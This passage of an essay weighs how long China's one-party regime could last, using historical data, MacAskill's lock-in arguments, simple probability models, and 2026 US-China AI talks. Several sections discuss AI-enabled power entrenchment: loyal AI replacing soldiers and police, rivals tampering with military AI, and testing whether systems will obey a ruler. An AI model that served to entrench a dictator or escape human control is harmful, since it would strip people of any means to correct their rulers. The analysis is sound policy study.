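China's regime has nearly every feature in the right-hand column. It is large and revolutionary, it taxes a huge economy, and it controls its media. Its army developed alongside the Party during two decades of war before 1949, and veterans of that war united the leadership behind the 1989 crackdown. If its risk of falling stayed at 1.1% a year, the regime would have a 57% chance of lasting another fifty years.

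That figure assumes the risk doesn't rise with age, and the evidence on old revolutionary regimes is thin because only four have lasted more than seventy years. The Soviet Union fell at 74 and Mexico's ruling party lost power at 85, both after the people who remembered their founding struggles had died. Vietnam's regime is about 72 and China's is 77. China's police are stronger than ever and its independent organisations remain weak, but the veterans of its revolution have gone. Xi Jinping's purge of his high command is hard to interpret. Levitsky and Way would not see it as a sign of disunity, because they think only a cohesive elite tolerates purges on that scale.

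American rivalry might slow the loss of unity, but it is a weaker threat than the one that first produced that unity. A shortage of chips is much less dangerous than an invasion. Revolutionary regimes founded after the Cold War, in Eritrea and Rwanda, also faced weaker threats and seem to have less cohesive elites as a result.

The chip controls have moved money and authority towards the centre in China, as Escribà-Folch and Wright's work would predict for a single-party regime. In March 2023, five months after the controls, the Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct technology policy. In 2024 the state launched its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan. The funds were already growing before the controls, from about 140 billion in 2014 to 200 billion in 2019, so the controls may account for only part of the increase.

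The clearest change is in the Party's relationship with private companies. Its harshest treatment of them came before the American chip controls, starting in November 2020, when regulators stopped the share sale of Jack Ma's finance company, Ant. After the controls, the government began to court technology entrepreneurs while also telling them which chips to buy and, reportedly, where not to travel. American pressure gave the Party and the companies a shared problem. Before 2022 a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, and now it has less choice. That ties business more closely to the state, though it is not evidence that party officials have become more loyal to Xi.

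### Nuclear weapons and AI

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and no foreign army has ever overthrown a government that had them, so a defeat like those that destroyed four of the young revolutionary regimes is very unlikely. The two powers could threaten each other for decades and get most of the political benefits of a siege with little danger of losing the capital. But officials may not unite out of fear of a threat that everyone knows will never be carried out. A limited defeat, for example over Taiwan, is still possible and would severely test Xi, though party officials could not give up power and return to barracks as Argentina's officers did.

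AI weakens the comparison with the past in a different way. War strengthened these regimes by making officials afraid to defect, giving officers experience of violence and forcing the state to recruit informers, about 11 million of them in the Soviet Union. If machines did more of these people's work, a regime could build a powerful police state without a war, as Chinese cities have begun to do by buying cameras after protests. The generational decay that Levitsky and Way describe would also matter less, because machines would not become less likely to fire on a crowd after the founders died.

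A ruler with an automated army would gain less from having an enemy, since he would need less loyalty from his officers, but he would also have more to fear from one. Germany could destroy Soviet armies in 1941 but had no means of making them change sides, whereas a rival with comparable AI might be able to tamper with the systems that run the army. No past war shows how likely such tampering would be to succeed.

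## What one permanently authoritarian pole would mean for values

A permanent Chinese regime would have a large say in any decision that humanity made together. Anthropic describes the two countries as competing to "shape the values, rules, and norms" of a future with AI. If one side could no longer change, the outcome would depend heavily on how powerful that side was and whether the other stayed free.

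The philosopher William MacAskill, who writes about how values could become permanent, describes rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that future rulers may have far better tools for eliminating rival beliefs.

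MacAskill cares more about whether values last than about whether a regime does, and either can last without the other. The Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949, but it forced farmers into communes under Mao and let them farm for themselves again under Deng. A party that ruled for a thousand years might change its views many times.

Technology could remove most of the ways ruling parties change their minds. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then giving copies of it every seat in the Politburo and every post in the army and police. He also thinks people may one day edit their own beliefs, and an official could then prove his loyalty by making himself unable to doubt the party. If most new minds are AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, a dictator's subjects might sincerely support him. He would not need to watch them, so a society whose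 values nobody could change might look freer than China does today.

### The possible outcomes

| Outcome | Whose values shape the future | Can people still correct mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Two lasting poles, one permanently authoritarian | Both sides', roughly in proportion to their power | In the democracy, yes; in the other, only if the rulers agree |
| The authoritarian pole wins | Its rulers' | Only if the rulers agree |
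| The democratic pole wins | Its voters', or those of whoever controls its AI | Yes, while it stays democratic |
| A treaty freezes both systems | Those of the leaders who signed it | Only where the treaty allows |
| The authoritarian pole gradually opens | Both populations' | Yes, in both |

Two poles can last only if neither can conquer or far outgrow the other. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found a way past them. He thinks the defenders' advantage could become permanent if people settled other star systems and those were easy to defend, since each power could then keep whatever it had claimed at the start. He admits this sounds like science fiction, but governments could negotiate rules for space long before anyone left the solar system, and 80,000 Hours lists the governance of space among the things an entrenched great power could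 shape.

MacAskill doesn't expect two equal poles to last. He thinks even a small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up its own development. If China trails by seven months and American capabilities double once a year, the United States is ahead by a factor of about 1.5. If they double every month, the factor is 128. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones so far, but at the pace of recent years that gap has been a fairly small disadvantage.

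It would matter a great deal who won. After a Chinese victory, no free society would be strong enough to object to anything the Party did. An American victory would leave a government that voters could still remove, though about 96% of humanity would have no vote in American elections. MacAskill also notes that any single dominant country no longer faces competitive pressure to change.

Gradual opening is the only outcome in which both populations could correct their governments' mistakes. It has happened in Taiwan, a Chinese-speaking society, where the ruling Kuomintang lifted martial law in 1987 after 38 years, won the first direct presidential election in 1996, and handed over power after losing the next one in 2000.

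### The ratchet

Suppose that in any decade a democratic pole has a 2% chance of becoming authoritarian, and an authoritarian pole has a 10% chance of becoming democratic. Over a long period, the two changes happen about equally often. If *x* is the share of time that a pole is democratic, then 0.02*x* = 0.10(1 − *x*), so *x* is 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or about 83%.

If AI makes opening impossible wherever authoritarian rule takes hold, a democratic pole that closes once can never reopen. With a 2% chance of closing each decade, its chance of still being open after *n* decades is 0.98ⁿ. That is 36% after 500 years and 13% after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

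| Chance per decade that an authoritarian pole opens | Chance that a pole democratic today is open in 500 years | Share of time open in the very long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 83% |
| 1% | 48% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 5% |
| 0% | 36% | 0% |

Whether an authoritarian regime could be literally permanent matters less than it seems to, because it would be nearly as bad if AI merely made political opening very rare. A 0.1% chance of opening over the next five centuries is hardly better than none.

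A permanently authoritarian pole also leaves the world with only one pole that could stay democratic. If both poles were democratic and their risks of becoming authoritarian were independent, the chance that at least one was still democratic after 500 years would be about 60%. With one pole permanently authoritarian, the chance is 36%.

These percentages are only illustrations, and history suggests that 10% is too high. Revolutionary autocracies have fallen at a rate of roughly 10% a decade, but more than half of all autocracies that fell were followed by another autocracy. If the chance of opening were 5%, a pole would be open 71% of the time in the long run.

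The calculation also assumes that the chances never change. But MacAskill, like Finnveden and colleagues, expects a government to use each period of security to prepare a longer one, so that its risk of falling keeps shrinking. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A democracy might do the same. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may already have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on their ideas. If the democratic pole's 2% risk shrank by a twentieth every decade, that pole would have about a 67% chance of never becoming authoritarian, and the ratchet would be much weaker.

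The ratchet argument therefore requires AI to secure dictatorships much better than it secures democracies. There is some reason to expect this. A dictator can use everything he has against anyone who might replace him, whereas a democracy has to hand its tools to the winner of each election, who may not give them up later. However, a democracy could build narrow protections, such as military AI that refuses any order to act against the legislature. Nobody has shown that such protections would work, but they seem no harder to build than an AI that stays loyal to a dictator after his death.

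The other assumption is that the two poles don't affect each other. If rivalry doubled the democracy's risk of closing to 4% a decade, its chance of being open after 500 years would fall from 36% to 13%. Democracies have traded liberty for security when they felt threatened. In 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens. Congress took until 1988 to apologise and pay compensation, but an authoritarian government would have been much less likely to do so at all.

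The foreign danger could also be non-military. 80,000 Hours reports that Bryan Caplan worries about governments adopting widespread surveillance out of fear of pandemics or AI. MacAskill expects similar pressure because surveillance might help stop people from building biological weapons.

Rivalry can also make a democracy freer. In 1952 the American Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination gave communist propagandists material, and two years later the Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional. The effect of rivalry on the 2% could therefore go either way. An authoritarian rival that looked successful would probably do more harm than one that merely looked dangerous, because voters might start to want what it had.

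### What a second set of values is worth

Two poles, even if one is authoritarian, preserve more variety than one world government would. If the surviving democracy made a terrible moral mistake that its citizens could not see, a society with different assumptions might notice it. People with different values can also trade. Suppose one group mainly wants to protect wilderness and another mainly wants many people to live well. If each controls half of every region, both can gain from a swap that gives the first group the mountains and the second the fertile plains.

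MacAskill thinks any form of dictatorship loses these gains from trade. He refers to *Convergence and Compromise*, his essay with Fin Moorhouse. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the essay argues that humanity could very possibly miss the best futures because they are a narrow target. With two poles, the governments could still trade, but people inside the authoritarian one could not bargain for values their rulers rejected, so the variety of values would mostly be the rulers' own.

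Differences in values can also do harm. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay, lists a section on the problem of threats. A government that knows what its rival cares about can threaten to damage it, for example by saying it will mistreat prisoners unless it gets concessions. Each side would then suffer because of what it values.

The benefit of variety has to be weighed against the size of the loss. Suppose an authoritarian pole permanently controls 30% of the world's resources, and society under its rule achieves a fifth of the good that a free society would. The world then loses 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of the good it could have had, even if the democracy makes no mistakes. Someone who simply adds up value would consider this as bad as a 24% chance of losing everything. But the argument depends almost entirely on the figure of a fifth. If people under the regime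 lived long, prosperous and mostly contented lives, the right figure might be four-fifths, and the loss would be 6%.

### Whose values a pole has

Neither country has a single set of values. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, in November 2026 President Trump called AI "almost completely good", Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to it, and a Democratic congresswoman called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. An election could bring supporters of any of these views to power. In China, the protesters of 2022 and the scholar who criticised Document No. 9 disagreed with their government. Taiwan is good evidence that Chinese culture does not require one-party rule.

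"Democratic" and "authoritarian" describe how a country chooses and removes its rulers more than what those rulers want, and a democratic majority can be cruel. Anthropic makes a related distinction when it says that its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party and that it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. If the regime became permanent, the values that lasted would be those of a few leaders, possibly one man. The same would be true in the United States if a small group used AI to seize power there.

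The Chinese government says its system is democratic. The State Council's 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, argues that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, and that the test of a system is whether it solves their problems. Officials also point to the hundreds of millions of people who have escaped poverty since the late 1970s. Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a deeper argument in *Against Political Equality* (2019). He writes that elected governments neglect people who cannot vote, including foreigners and future generations, and proposes pairing an elected chamber with one whose members are chosen for ability.

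Bai's objection is strong here, because nearly everyone a permanent arrangement would affect is not yet born. Beijing makes a similar point about foreigners. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi calls for China and the United States to discuss globally applicable rules. The complaint is fair, though China has an obvious interest in rules that Washington does not write alone.

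None of these arguments supports permanence. If a government deserves to rule because it performs well, people need some way to judge its performance and replace it when it fails. Chinese citizens have neither free newspapers nor competitive elections. The Party has corrected serious mistakes, including Mao's farming policy and zero-Covid, but it did so when its leaders chose to, and it changed the farming policy only after tens of millions of people had died. Bai's concern for future generations counts even more heavily against permanence, because they would have no say in a system their ancestors had made impossible to change.

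### What the two governments have agreed so far

An agreement between the poles could reduce the danger of war and uncontrolled AI, but it could also help to secure the authoritarian regime. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments agreed on a new dialogue, but on nothing as ambitious as a treaty to freeze both systems. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a plan to Chinese officials for sharing warnings about AI and kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

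Five days later, as Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

Bessent said future talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He added in a November speech that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

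Details of the planned US-China AI incident channel have come slowly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. The governments scheduled a round of talks for November. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

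Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its new chip rule. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

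A rule about human control could make permanent dictatorship harder, because the argument that a dictatorship could become permanent depends on replacing soldiers who might refuse an order. If humans had to take part in every use of force, including against a country's own citizens, some of those soldiers would keep their jobs. The understanding Bessent described is much weaker. A single human giving the order might satisfy it, and in a dictatorship that human could be the dictator. It also seems to be about war rather than policing.

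Cooperation on testing could help a dictator, who would need better ways to check whether an AI system will obey before trusting one with his army. The same methods reduce the chance that either country loses control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, so sharing them is probably still worthwhile. Negotiators could limit the benefit to the regime by sharing methods for detecting dangerous capabilities before methods for making systems loyal.

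Calmer relations also suit Xi at home. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that he wants stable ties with the United States before the 2027 Party Congress, where observers widely expect him to win a fourth term, while purges continue at the top of the Party. On 24 November the authorities opened an investigation into a Politburo member, the fourth this cycle. But hostility can also help a ruler by giving him an enemy to blame. If Xi can benefit from both, a modest thaw is unlikely to strengthen or weaken the Party's hold on power much.

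The regime would gain much more from a promise by Washington never to undermine it. Xi told President Biden in November 2024 that China's "path and system" was a red line that the United States must not challenge. The announced terms of the AI dialogue include no such promise, and an ordinary promise would bind only until a later president broke it.

MacAskill, like Finnveden and colleagues, thinks AI could remove that limitation by enforcing a treaty itself. All the military and police AI in both countries would refuse any order that broke the treaty. Each side would have to inspect the other's systems closely enough to be sure what they would do. Nobody can do this today, but he expects it to become possible in principle. He also thinks some of these treaties would benefit both sides because they could prevent wars. But if a treaty also protected each country's form of government, American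 voters could no longer stop their country's AI from defending a dictatorship.

Such treaties need not be permanent. Another essay in the Forethought collection lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways of keeping humanity's options open. The two governments already make such commitments in trade, and their current truce expires on 10 January 2027. An AI treaty that lapsed every twenty years unless both countries renewed it could still prevent accidents and wars, while letting each new generation of leaders drop the guarantee.
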